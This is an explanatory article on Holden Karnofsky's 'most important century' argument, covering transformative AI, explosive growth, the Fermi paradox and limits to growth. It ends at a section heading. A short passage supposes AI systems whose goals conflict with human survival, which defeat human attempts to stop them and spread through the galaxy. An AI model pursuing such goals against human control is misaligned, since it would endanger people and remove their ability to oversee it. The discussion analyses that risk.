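# The argument that AI makes the twenty-first century the most important in history

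## What the argument claims and where it comes from

The "most important century" hypothesis is the idea that the twenty-first century could matter more to humanity's future than any other. AI might take over scientific research and speed it up enormously. Within years or decades, the world could then reach a state that most people would expect only thousands of years from now, if ever. Holden Karnofsky, an American grantmaker, made the case in a 2021 series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. He thought such a future could be very good or very bad, and that people alive now might be able to influence which.

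### Why a grantmaker wrote it

Karnofsky came to the subject through charity work. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, such as those that hand out bed nets to prevent malaria. GiveWell's work with two rich donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, grew into Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had recommended more than $1 billion in grants by 2021. Karnofsky was by then its co-chief executive. His colleague Alexander Berger ran the grants for global health and wellbeing, and Karnofsky ran those based on longtermism, the view that our effects on the very long-run future matter most, or at least a great deal, because far more people may live in the future than are alive today. Karnofsky left in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy.

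In Wiblin's 2021 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy was committing large amounts of money and talent based on a belief that nobody had written down in one place. The reasoning was scattered across conversations, whiteboards and Google Docs, where a sceptic could hardly examine it.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky announced that the risks of AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy, partly because he saw at least a 10% chance of world-changing AI within twenty years. In a companion post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he conceded that this estimate came out of "a large number of undocumented conversations". He had discussed it most with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three AI researchers who were also his close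 friends. Open Philanthropy's grants included $30 million to OpenAI, which came up again when Karnofsky appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*.

Open Philanthropy's staff spent about two years turning the main parts of the argument into technical reports that outsiders could criticize. The reports were long and dense, and readers could not easily see how they fitted together, so Karnofsky wrote the essays to provide an outline. He also wanted to recruit people. He told Wiblin that money was no longer the main limit on longtermist grantmaking, and that too few people saw the world in a way that would make them good candidates for a grant.

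### The chain of claims

Without its technical vocabulary, the argument has five links:

1. The long-run future could be radically unfamiliar. With enough technology, a civilization could spread through the galaxy and last for billions of years, as a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between.
2. AI could bring that future soon. If machines could do research, progress that looks like the work of 100,000 years might take ten years, or one.
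3. AI of this kind will more likely than not arrive this century. Karnofsky's forecast in 2021 was about a two-in-three chance by 2100.
4. The outcome could last. Whoever or whatever is in charge when civilization spreads might be able to fix its rulers or its values more or less permanently.
5. People living now can affect the outcome, provided they can work out which actions would help.

Karnofsky gave these links different weight. In his guide to the AI essays on Cold Takes, he calls the second link the most central point of the series. He was much less sure of the fourth, and devoted an appendix to it as a weak point, where he wrote that most of the spirit of the hypothesis would survive without it. If the second link is false, the strange future may still come, but over many centuries, and this century would no longer be special. If the fifth is false, the century could be as momentous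 as he feared, but nothing useful could be done about it. In his summary of the argument, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he calls the fifth link a big "if" and admits that many well-meant actions might make things worse.

### The vocabulary

Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term, and its meaning has loosened a little over time. In 2016 Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more concrete test, which a technology could pass in any of three ways. It could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other epoch-making technology. It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or account for more than half of its wages. Or it could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for example as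 a weapon or a surveillance system. In the 2021 essays the term means AI powerful enough to bring the world into a new, qualitatively different future.

He wanted a looser category than "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them might transform the world while lacking many human abilities, and it would not need to be conscious.

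The essays focus on one kind of transformative AI, which Karnofsky named PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that does everything humans now do to advance science and technology, whether as one program or a large collection of specialised ones.

Such systems might cause explosive growth, meaning economic growth many times faster than today's. The world economy now grows by a few percent a year and has doubled every few decades over the last century. Karnofsky imagines an economy that doubles every year, or even every month. This growth would come from a loop in which AI systems produce ideas that make it cheaper to build and run more AI systems, which then produce more ideas. The yearly growth rate would keep rising, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it stays the same.

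Karnofsky's main example of what such a burst of research could produce is digital people, hypothetical software minds as capable as humans, such as detailed simulations of human brains. A computer could copy them, run them at high speed or reset them to an earlier state. Digital people could live anywhere a computer can run, which would make it easier to settle other star systems. They are also the clearest example of how lock-in could happen, a state in which key features of a society, such as who rules it or which values dominate, stay fixed indefinitely. Digital people need not age or die, and whoever controlled the software around them could program it to undo any change of regime.

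If PASTA systems had goals that conflicted with human survival and could defeat human attempts to stop them, they might spread through the galaxy instead of humans. Karnofsky also counts this outcome as a reason to call the century the most important, because his claim is about how much is at stake, whether the result is catastrophe or success.

### Two meanings of "most important", and their odds

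The title has two senses, which Karnofsky separates in an appendix to Cold Takes' *"Most Important Century" Series* (2021).

The first version of the claim is that this is the most important century for humanity, because during it humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. Digital people or AI systems with goals of their own might take over that role, or civilization might end. This century would then be humans' best chance to shape whatever comes after them. Karnofsky puts the odds that this version is true at 50% or more if something like PASTA arrives this century.

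In the second, more ambitious sense, this would be the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. Here the new main force also builds highly stable civilizations that have locked-in values and fill the galaxy for billions of years, and enough of the locking-in happens before 2100. He gives this at least a 25% chance, again if something like PASTA arrives.

Both figures therefore need multiplying by the chance that the technology comes at all. With Karnofsky's own two-in-three forecast, the sums are:

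- first meaning: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3
- second meaning: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6

The two results should not be added, since most futures that satisfy the second meaning also satisfy the first. The multiplication also combines a forecast for transformative AI with odds that assume PASTA. This mismatch matters little, because Karnofsky says in an endnote that the forecasts he relied on refer to something at least as capable as PASTA.

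The forecast is a larger source of error. Karnofsky wrote that he could feel some sympathy for a probability as low as one in three by 2100, and would have trouble understanding one above 90%. If his conditional odds stay the same and only the forecast changes, the results vary widely.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2100 | First meaning | Second meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | about 17% | about 8% |
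| 2 in 3 (Karnofsky's own) | about 33% | about 17% |
| 9 in 10 | 45% | about 23% |

This also holds fixed the least supported numbers, the 50% and the 25%, which aren't based on any model or data set. Karnofsky says he doesn't mean the 25% to be precise, and that he made it half the 50% because it seemed roughly half as likely. Products of such guesses are too imprecise to rank AI against another cause that scores a little higher or lower. They also leave out the fifth link, since even if the century has a one-in-three chance of being decisive, a given grant or law might not improve it.

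Some longtermists reason that the future is so vast that even a minute chance of improving it outweighs everything else. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he had never been comfortable making a big bet on that basis. He preferred to start from the claim that something enormous may well be coming, and thought the case held even if one valued preventing an AI catastrophe at only a hundred times the lives of everyone on Earth today. His argument needs probabilities in the tens of percent, or not far below. Multiplying his estimates gives only rough figures, but they show that he believed in probabilities of that size. He suggested that much might still follow if the chance were 0.1%, but said he wasn't sure.

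One objection to the first meaning is that earlier centuries also shaped the future. Without the Scientific Revolution, there would be no AI. Karnofsky answers that the effects of those earlier actions were chaotic and nobody could have predicted them, whereas people close to the transition can better foresee the effects of what they do. That seems right, though his admission that he did not know which actions would help seems to weaken the answer a little.

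Karnofsky was not much attached to the superlative in "most important century", a phrase he described as a "wake-up call". He suggested that the first bacteria could have lived in the most important five-billion-year period and a digital person in 2080 could be living in the most important decade, and that both could be true. If something more remarkable happens five billion years from now, the title will be wrong, but he would still consider the general idea "importantly right".

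### Where the ideas came from

Karnofsky claimed almost no originality, and the argument's moral starting point is older than his essays. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all the generations that might have followed. Parfit later wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". Karnofsky's reading list on Cold Takes, *Key sources for the "most important century" series*, does not include Parfit, and Karnofsky encountered the idea in Nick Bostrom's version.

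In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalls meeting Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar soon after he founded GiveWell. They pointed him to "Astronomical Waste", an essay of about five pages by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It concludes that anyone who wants to maximise expected wellbeing should in practice minimise existential risk, the risk of extinction or of some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Karnofsky distrusted such a large conclusion from a short argument. Friends he discussed it with thought such reasoning seemed "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

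In the same circle, Karnofsky came across Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) warned that a very powerful AI would not necessarily share human values. He found the idea fascinating but declined to act on it. Hardly any recognised experts endorsed it, and he took this to mean they had good counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. In 2012 he wrote a long critique of the institute.

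Karnofsky changed his mind when he went looking for those counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning and gathered that most of their colleagues had no worked-out reason for dismissing the risk. They just weren't interested, or were afraid of looking unserious. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem, and the criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field covered the question. His 2021 essays say much the same about the whole hypothesis, that expert consensus neither supports nor contradicts it because no field studies it. This is a fair reason to stop treating experts' silence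 as a refutation, though it does not show that the argument would survive if a field did examine it.

Much of the economic side of the argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In 2000 he modelled history as a series of ever faster modes of growth and asked when the next might begin. He later argued that growth at today's pace cannot last more than a few thousand years, and in *Age of Em* he described in detail a society of simulated human brains. That book inspired much of Karnofsky's essay on digital people, though Karnofsky thought it too specific in many places. Karnofsky also traces much of his thinking to Shulman, Amodei and the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

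The essays rely most on reports from Open Philanthropy. David Roodman projected future economic growth from its long-run history. Tom Davidson examined whether AI could cause explosive growth. In a separate report, he estimated when such AI might arrive, using little more than the amount of effort people had put into the field. Ajeya Cotra also forecast when it might arrive, by comparing the computing power needed to train AI with quantities taken from brains and evolution. Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power matches a human brain, and wrote another report on the danger of power-seeking AI.

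Karnofsky disclosed that he helped run the organisation that produced this research. Outside experts reviewed several of the reports, and Open Philanthropy published their comments. Roodman's report had no such review, but Davidson's did, and it covers much of the same ground. Still, the growth projections, the AI forecasts and the essay series that connects them all came from colleagues who read one another's drafts and had already committed heavily to the conclusion. Where the reports agree, they are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be.

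## Why every view of humanity's long-term future looks strange

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), Karnofsky says he doubted the hypothesis for years, mainly because it sounded too grand. Someone who believes they live at the turning point of galactic history seems far more likely to be deluded than right. He replies that expecting AI to come later, or expecting nothing much to happen, is strange in the same way. He calls a view "wild" if it gives us such a special place in time that we should re-examine it.

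The argument has six steps:

1. Given enough time, a civilization from Earth could probably build lasting settlements across the galaxy.
2. The galaxy looks empty, so nobody else seems to have done it.
3. Either our descendants (digital or machine ones included) will do it, or they won't.
4. If they do, we live at the very start of the process, whether it begins this century or in 100,000 years.
5. To be sure that they won't, one would need extraordinary confidence about the limits of technology, people's long-run choices, extinction or aliens.
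6. So no view of the long-term future is ordinary, and strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject one.

He finds it hard to judge whether filling the galaxy would be good, especially if it stopped other life from ever emerging.

### The galactic timeline

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old. Karnofsky allows another 1.4 billion years for filling the galaxy. He gets this figure by dividing the distance to the far edge of the Milky Way by the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and he thinks it is probably a massive overestimate. The two periods total about 15.2 billion years, so on a chart 1,500 pixels wide, each pixel covers about ten million years.

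Karnofsky thinks expansion could begin this century or soon after. A more conservative person might say 500 years, roughly the time since the Scientific Revolution began. A very conservative one might expect today's civilizations to collapse and many others to rise and fall before expansion begins in 100,000 years, ten times as long as civilization has existed. On the chart, 100,000 years is a hundredth of a pixel, so all three dates appear at the same point. In all three cases, we are among the first tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live.

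A faster expansion would look even stranger. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that spreading through the galaxy would take 1 to 100 million years, so the change from empty to full would take up at most ten pixels on the timeline.

Spreading across the galaxy may be feasible with spacecraft much faster than today's. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) puts a trip to the nearest star at about 100,000 years at the speed of the New Horizons probe. Engineers have sketched faster designs. Project Daedalus, a fusion rocket, might reach 12% of the speed of light, and Breakthrough Starshot's tiny laser-driven sails might reach 20%. At 12%, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide takes about 830,000 years, not counting stops. Instead of launching billions of ships, the home planet could send a few self-replicating probes, which would mine material wherever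 they landed and build copies of themselves. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) recounts Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's argument that even other galaxies may be within reach over cosmological time.

These are mostly estimates about physics. Nobody has built a machine that can repair and copy itself for thousands of years far from home. Karnofsky expected many readers to find the first step intuitive and chose not to defend it in depth, so it's best to treat it as only plausible.

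### Ways it might never happen

Karnofsky lists the possibilities himself, with a reply to some of them:

- Settling other star systems is effectively impossible, even after another 100,000 years of trying.
- It's possible, but nobody wants to do it, or those who don't want it block those who do.
- Settlements can't survive on many planets for billions of years.
- Humanity destroys itself first. But if misaligned AI is the cause, the AI could spread through the galaxy instead.
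- Another species fills the galaxy before we do. But none seems to have managed it in 13.8 billion years, and on his slow schedule only about 1.5 billion are left.
- Another species already has, and is hiding. It would then be leaving alone a vast amount of energy from the stars we can see, energy it could use for its own defence.
- All this is a dream or a simulation.
- Something nobody has thought of gets in the way.

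He gives these a combined probability of more than 50%, so he thinks a galactic future is less likely than not. But he would "feel very weird" calling these overwhelmingly likely. He doesn't break the total down, which makes it hard to check. One commenter, Michael St Jules, estimated close to 50-50 and said he wouldn't call even estimates somewhat outside the 10% to 90% range unreasonable.

Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes the astronomer Michael Garrett's suggestion that advanced AI is the "great filter", Robin Hanson's term for whatever stops almost all life from becoming a visible civilization. This would explain an empty galaxy only if the AI systems destroyed their makers and then did not spread through space themselves.

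### Why the galaxy looks empty

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" at Los Alamos in 1950. There are hundreds of billions of stars in the galaxy, and civilizations have had billions of years to spread, so the lack of any sign of them seems to need explaining. This is called the Fermi paradox, although *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) credits David Viewing with first stating it explicitly, in 1975.

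Karnofsky's explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare. He relies on one analysis, by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. It starts from the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy:

N = R × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f<sub>p</sub> is the share of stars with planets, and n<sub>e</sub> is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the share of habitable planets where life begins, the share of planets with life that produce intelligence, and the share of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable.

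People usually put in a single best guess for each factor, which can be very misleading. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) gives the example of God flipping a coin and making ten billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of no civilizations at all, so an empty sky shouldn't be surprising.

Sandberg and colleagues give a toy example with nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is at its midpoint of 0.1, the chance of a civilization at any given star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10<sup>-44</sup>. If one instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

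They then used ranges based on their own reading of the science. The average N was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Once they took into account that nobody has seen any aliens, the figure for the galaxy rose to between 53% and 99.6%.

The range is that wide because the estimate depends on what one counts as the observation. A lack of radio signals from nearby stars barely changes it, while the absence of alien settlers changes it a great deal, but only for someone who already thinks settlement is possible. The second step of Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on the first more than it appears to.

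Our failure to detect other civilizations is, on its own, only weak evidence that there are none. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) modelled the chance that Earth would have picked up a signal during its roughly 65 years of listening. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance was below 42%, and it was below 6% if other planets take about as long as Earth did to produce a civilization.

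The claim that life is rare depends heavily on f<sub>l</sub>, the share of habitable planets where life begins, which accounts for most of the spread in the 2018 analysis. Sandberg and colleagues gave the underlying rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. If we instead assume that life begins on somewhere between 1% and 100% of habitable planets, and keep their other ranges, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy drops to about 20%. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe drops to zero, because setting every factor to its lowest value still gives an N of one in ten million, above their cut-off of one in ten billion.

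Life's early appearance on Earth is only weak evidence for the narrower range. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded from it, with 95% confidence, that life starts on more than 13% of Earth-like planets. But *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) traces their result to a starting assumption that already favoured moderate probabilities. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) also found that the starting assumption largely determines the answer, and that life's early start is consistent with life being arbitrarily rare. So a very wide range is defensible, though the figure of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgement call.

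It matters a good deal which factor is the small one. If life hardly ever begins, the hardest step is behind us, and we can infer little about our prospects from the empty galaxy. If life is common, something else keeps the galaxy empty, and we may still face it. Karnofsky accepts this and says that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would move him a long way from his view. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) finds that, under two standard starting assumptions, discovering even primitive life on another planet would be a bad sign for humanity's future, though this can change if the difficulties of the separate steps are linked.

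### If aliens are already on their way

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from a different puzzle, why humans have appeared so early. If life has to get through n hard steps, each usually taking longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of finishing them all by time t grows as t<sup>n</sup>. With six steps, the paper's middle estimate, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so nearly all civilizations ought to arise long after ours.

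In the "grabby" civilizations model, humanity appeared early because new civilizations won't be able to arise later, once others have taken the empty space. Grabby civilizations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. We don't see them because they travel almost as fast as their own light, which would reach us only shortly before they did. On this model, they already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

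That would put an end date on our opportunity, but 200 million years is still only twenty pixels. The model's result for quiet civilizations, those that never expand visibly, is more worrying. For even one other to have existed in our galaxy, the chance that a quiet civilization turns into a grabby one has to be below about one in 10,000. These results all assume that our date is a typical sample of when expanding civilizations are born, which may be wrong. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* also questions whether expansion has to be visible, since machines might spread quietly through a galaxy that still looked empty.

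### Whether "never" is really a wild view

Corbet's principle of "radical mundanity" favours whichever explanation for the absence of visible alien civilizations makes us least special. He suggests that the galaxy has a modest number of civilizations, perhaps 100,000 (he calls the way he got this figure somewhat arbitrary), and that all of them level off at a technology not hugely beyond ours. They might be able to send out self-replicating probes, but they worry that the probes would turn on them, and they lose interest after meeting a few similar neighbours. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests another limit, that civilizations may be unable to sustain exponential expansion.

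This explanation works only if fear and boredom stop every civilization from sending probes. If each of 100,000 civilizations had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending them anyway, about a hundred would have done it. Corbet concedes that this is probably the weakest part of his argument. A hard limit on technology would be a better explanation, because the same physics applies to everyone, but *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) calls a universal ceiling "a strong, contrived and unfounded assumption".

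Extinction is a simpler way to reach "never", since it only has to happen once if we are alone. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, Evelyn Ciara used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years, which are one in six overall and one in ten from AI, leaving about one in fifteen from everything else. If all of that remaining risk meant extinction and the rate never changed, humanity would have a 71% chance of lasting 500 years and about a 0.1% chance of lasting 10,000. So anyone who expects expansion to begin in 100,000 years must also expect the risk to fall substantially. Karnofsky replied that plain extinction would not be "particularly wild", but that he found it wild to be sure of it.

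This is a bigger concession than it sounds, because if expansion doesn't happen, the strange thing is mostly how confident someone would have to be of that in advance, rather than our position in time. Karnofsky also argues in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* that even if we stay on Earth forever, we live in a brief burst of growth and discovery that can't last. That is unusual, but much less astonishing than living at the founding of a galactic civilization. So "all possible views" are not equally wild. The weaker claim, that nobody has good grounds for putting the probability of a galactic future close to zero, seems right, and it may be all he needs.

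### A special era is not a special century

Even if every step holds, the argument singles out an era that could be 100,000 years long, and this century is a thousandth of that. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel raised this objection in the comments on the essay, distinguishing "structural wildness", where the world itself is bizarre, from "temporal wildness", where the time we live in is bizarre. Quantum mechanics is structurally wild, but that doesn't make anyone's claim to live at a decisive moment more believable.

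Temporal wildness might slightly weaken the objection that such claims are too unlikely in advance. Garfinkel gave an example in which there is a 20% chance that the most consequential century falls within the next 10,000 years. That period contains 100 centuries, so the chance that it is this one is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2%. This is much higher than the chance given by the objection's starting point, which treats all centuries in a vast future alike. Karnofsky said that this sounded right and that he had meant temporal wildness.

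To get from 0.2% to the one in six that Karnofsky's own estimates imply for the more ambitious version of the hypothesis, the evidence about AI would have to favour this century by about a hundred to one. Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the material about weird times only answers an objection, and that once it is accepted, the claim about AI is "only a moderate quantitative update". On Garfinkel's numbers, the update is rather large. Those numbers may be too low for this century, since they spread the 20% evenly over 100 centuries even though growth is already unusually fast in ours.

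### Simulations and observer selection

In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano wrote that doubting AI forecasts doesn't help much in finding the mistake. He thought a sceptic would probably have to doubt that the stars are real and that humanity could reach them. The usual reason for such doubt is the simulation argument. If advanced civilizations run many simulations of early history, most people with experiences like ours are inside one and are wrong about where their descendants can go.

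Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, asks what this would mean for people trying to do good. Most simulations are probably short, because the computing power needed for one long simulation could run many short ones. That makes our influence over the far future smaller than it appears, while any short-term help we give is repeated in every copy. In a rough calculation, he still found working on the far future better by several orders of magnitude. Another commenter on Karnofsky's essay compared us to a newly elected president. Most people who believe they are president may be delusional, but the country still needs the real president to act as one.

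Observer-selection arguments more directly challenge the prediction that humanity will fill the galaxy. They often use the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) explains how this leads to the Doomsday argument. Suppose the number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Being born as early as we were is a thousand times more likely under the smaller total, so the odds of the smaller total relative to the larger one rise by a factor of a thousand. The shift would be far larger if the alternative were a population that fills the galaxy.

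*Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* argues that if some civilizations grow to span galaxies, most observers should belong to one, so we should expect with very high confidence to belong to one too. We don't, so either almost no civilization gets that big or the reasoning is flawed. The paper leaves both possibilities open.

At face value, these are better arguments for "never" than fear or boredom. But a lot depends on who counts as an observer, which might be all sentient beings or only people exactly like you. The narrowest class excludes future people, so the effect disappears. The arguments also count against expansion in 100,000 years as much as against expansion this century, so they don't support the view that humanity will expand across the galaxy, but later.

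## Why today's economic growth cannot last, and what its history suggests

At best, the emptiness of the galaxy narrows the most important time in history to an era that might last 100,000 years. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, narrows it further by looking at the world economy. Growth as fast as today's began only about two centuries ago, though people tend to treat it as normal, and he calculates that it can last at most another 8,200 years.

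### Running out of atoms

Karnofsky assumes growth of 2% a year. The world economy has lately grown faster, but part of that comes from poorer countries catching up, and 2% is his estimate for the richest ones. At this rate an economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of

1.02<sup>8,200</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>70</sup>

The Milky Way has fewer atoms than that. Karnofsky calculates that it has at most about 5.4 × 10<sup>69</sup>, using a high estimate of its mass and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element. Each atom would then have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy.

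Most of the inputs hardly change the 8,200-year estimate. Nobody could travel more than 8,200 light years in that time, so much of the galaxy would be out of reach. But even if people could use only a millionth of its atoms, the limit would come just 700 years sooner. The growth rate matters more, since at 1% a year the limit would be about 16,300 years away.

The argument comes from Hanson's *Limits to growth* (2009). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes him as saying that the world economy doubles roughly every fifteen years, and that at that rate it would grow by a factor of 10<sup>200</sup> over ten thousand years. On Econlib (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan found it strange that Hanson sounded so pessimistic after speculating that the economy might soon double every few days. The ideas are compatible, because a faster-growing economy reaches its limits sooner.

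### Running out of energy

The physicist Tom Murphy made a similar calculation for energy on his blog, Do the Math. He assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or about tenfold per century. His university, UC San Diego, puts current use at 18 terawatts, which would grow to 100 terawatts by 2100 and 1,000 by 2200. In about 400 years we would need more power than reaches the Earth as sunlight, and in about 1,350 years we would need the Sun's total output. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so after eleven more centuries, or about 2,450 years from now, we would need the output of all of them.

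Fusion or another new energy source wouldn't help, because it would have to produce more power than the Sun. Waste heat would also stop growth much earlier. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, Murphy calculates that this heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source.

These limits are firmer than the one on atoms because they apply to energy, a physical quantity, rather than to GDP, an amount of money. But they only show that energy use has to level off. Murphy argues that GDP must then level off too. If the economy kept growing on a fixed supply of energy, he says, energy would become so cheap relative to everything else that one person could buy all of it. He thinks this can't happen to something everyone needs in order to eat, so energy's share of spending would stop falling at some point, say 5%,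 and the other 95% of the economy would have to stop growing too. The last step doesn't seem to follow, because energy could keep its 5% share if its price rose as the economy grew and people kept finding better uses for the same supply.

### Value without matter

The strongest objection to the atoms calculation is that value need not use up matter. GDP adds up what people pay for things, and they may pay more for a better arrangement of the same atoms. An email does most of what a letter did with much less material. New arrangements won't run out soon. *Melancholy Hues* (Naudé, 2023) quotes the economist Paul Romer, who pointed out that there are more ways to combine ten chemical elements than there have been seconds since the Big Bang.

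But the number of possible recipes says nothing about how good the best one is. That is the question Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, takes up with a thought experiment:

1. Take the best second of your life, and suppose it was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year.
2. Imagine a "perfect year" in which every second is that good. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so it is worth 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> of today's world economies.
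3. Now turn every atom in the galaxy into a person having a perfect year. With 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, the total is 3 × 10<sup>77</sup> of today's world economies.
4. Growth of 2% a year gets there in about 9,000 years.
5. After another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

(Karnofsky's own figure in the fourth step is 9,150 years, because he put ten times too many seconds in a year. It makes no difference to the conclusion.)

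He doesn't claim that this is impossible, since our descendants might redesign minds to have experiences far beyond ours. But he thinks a civilization that knew how to do this would quickly arrange its matter in close to the best possible way. After that, it's hard to see why it would keep improving by 2% every year for ten thousand years.

The reply assumes that GDP measures well-being, or at least some kind of real value. Karnofsky openly says that by 2% growth he means "really real growth", in which the world gets 2% more each year of whatever is valuable about its output. He relies on this assumption from the first step, when he says that the best second can't be worth more than the world's output for a year because that output included it. But GDP measures what people pay, and the best moments of a life may cost nothing. Statisticians also measure growth over long periods by linking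 many short comparisons, each using the prices of its time. Ten thousand years of such links may not show how much better life had become.

So measured GDP could perhaps keep growing by 2% a year after life had stopped getting better. But the growth people care about would still have ended, which is what Karnofsky's argument requires. His reply is convincing as an argument about real improvement, though he says he never meant it as a mathematical proof.

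### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

If growth of 2% can last at most another 82 centuries, ours will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. The exception would be a history in which economies repeatedly collapse and grow back. Karnofsky sees three ways for the present pace to end:

- Stagnation: growth slows down and eventually more or less stops.
- Explosion: growth speeds up until the economy reaches its limits. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20.
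- Collapse: a catastrophe wipes out humanity, or sets it back so far that it never grows this fast again.

The calculation doesn't show which of these will happen. Murphy expects physical growth to end within a century or two and wants people to plan for a steady state. Naudé, an economist who cites Karnofsky, agrees that growth can't continue indefinitely but expects society to collapse, and hopes people can manage the collapse well enough to build a new kind of economy afterwards. Karnofsky doesn't think stagnation is the most likely outcome, because growth has sped up over the long run.

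The calculation also doesn't show that the change will come this century. If today's pace were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance that it ends in this one would be about 1.2%. Growth could also slow very gradually. If the economy grew each year by a fixed amount equal to 2% of its present size, its growth rate would slowly fall towards zero. After 8,200 years the economy would be 165 times as large as today, which the number of atoms doesn't rule out. Karnofsky needs the evidence from history to argue that something dramatic may happen soon, and not just that today's growth can't last.

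### How growth can speed up

A simple equation describes growth that depends on the size of the economy:

dY/dt = aY<sup>1+b</sup>

Y is the size of the economy, t is time, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY<sup>b</sup>. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and the economy grows exponentially. As the economy gets bigger, the growth rate falls if b is negative and rises if b is positive.

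When b is positive, something odd happens. Starting from an economy of size Y<sub>0</sub>, the solution is

Y = (Y<sub>0</sub><sup>−b</sup> − abt)<sup>−1/b</sup>

The part in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a definite time, when Y becomes infinite. If g is the growth rate today, that time is

T = 1 / (b × g)

With growth of 3% and b = 0.5, T is 1 / (0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. The economy first doubles in about 19.5 years. Each doubling raises the growth rate by about 41%, so the next ones take 13.8 years, 9.8 years, 6.9 years and so on. T is finite because these times shrink fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into 67 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. Growth takes 60 of the 67 years to reach 30% a year.

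In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they seem to have picked partly as a joke. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### Roodman's projection

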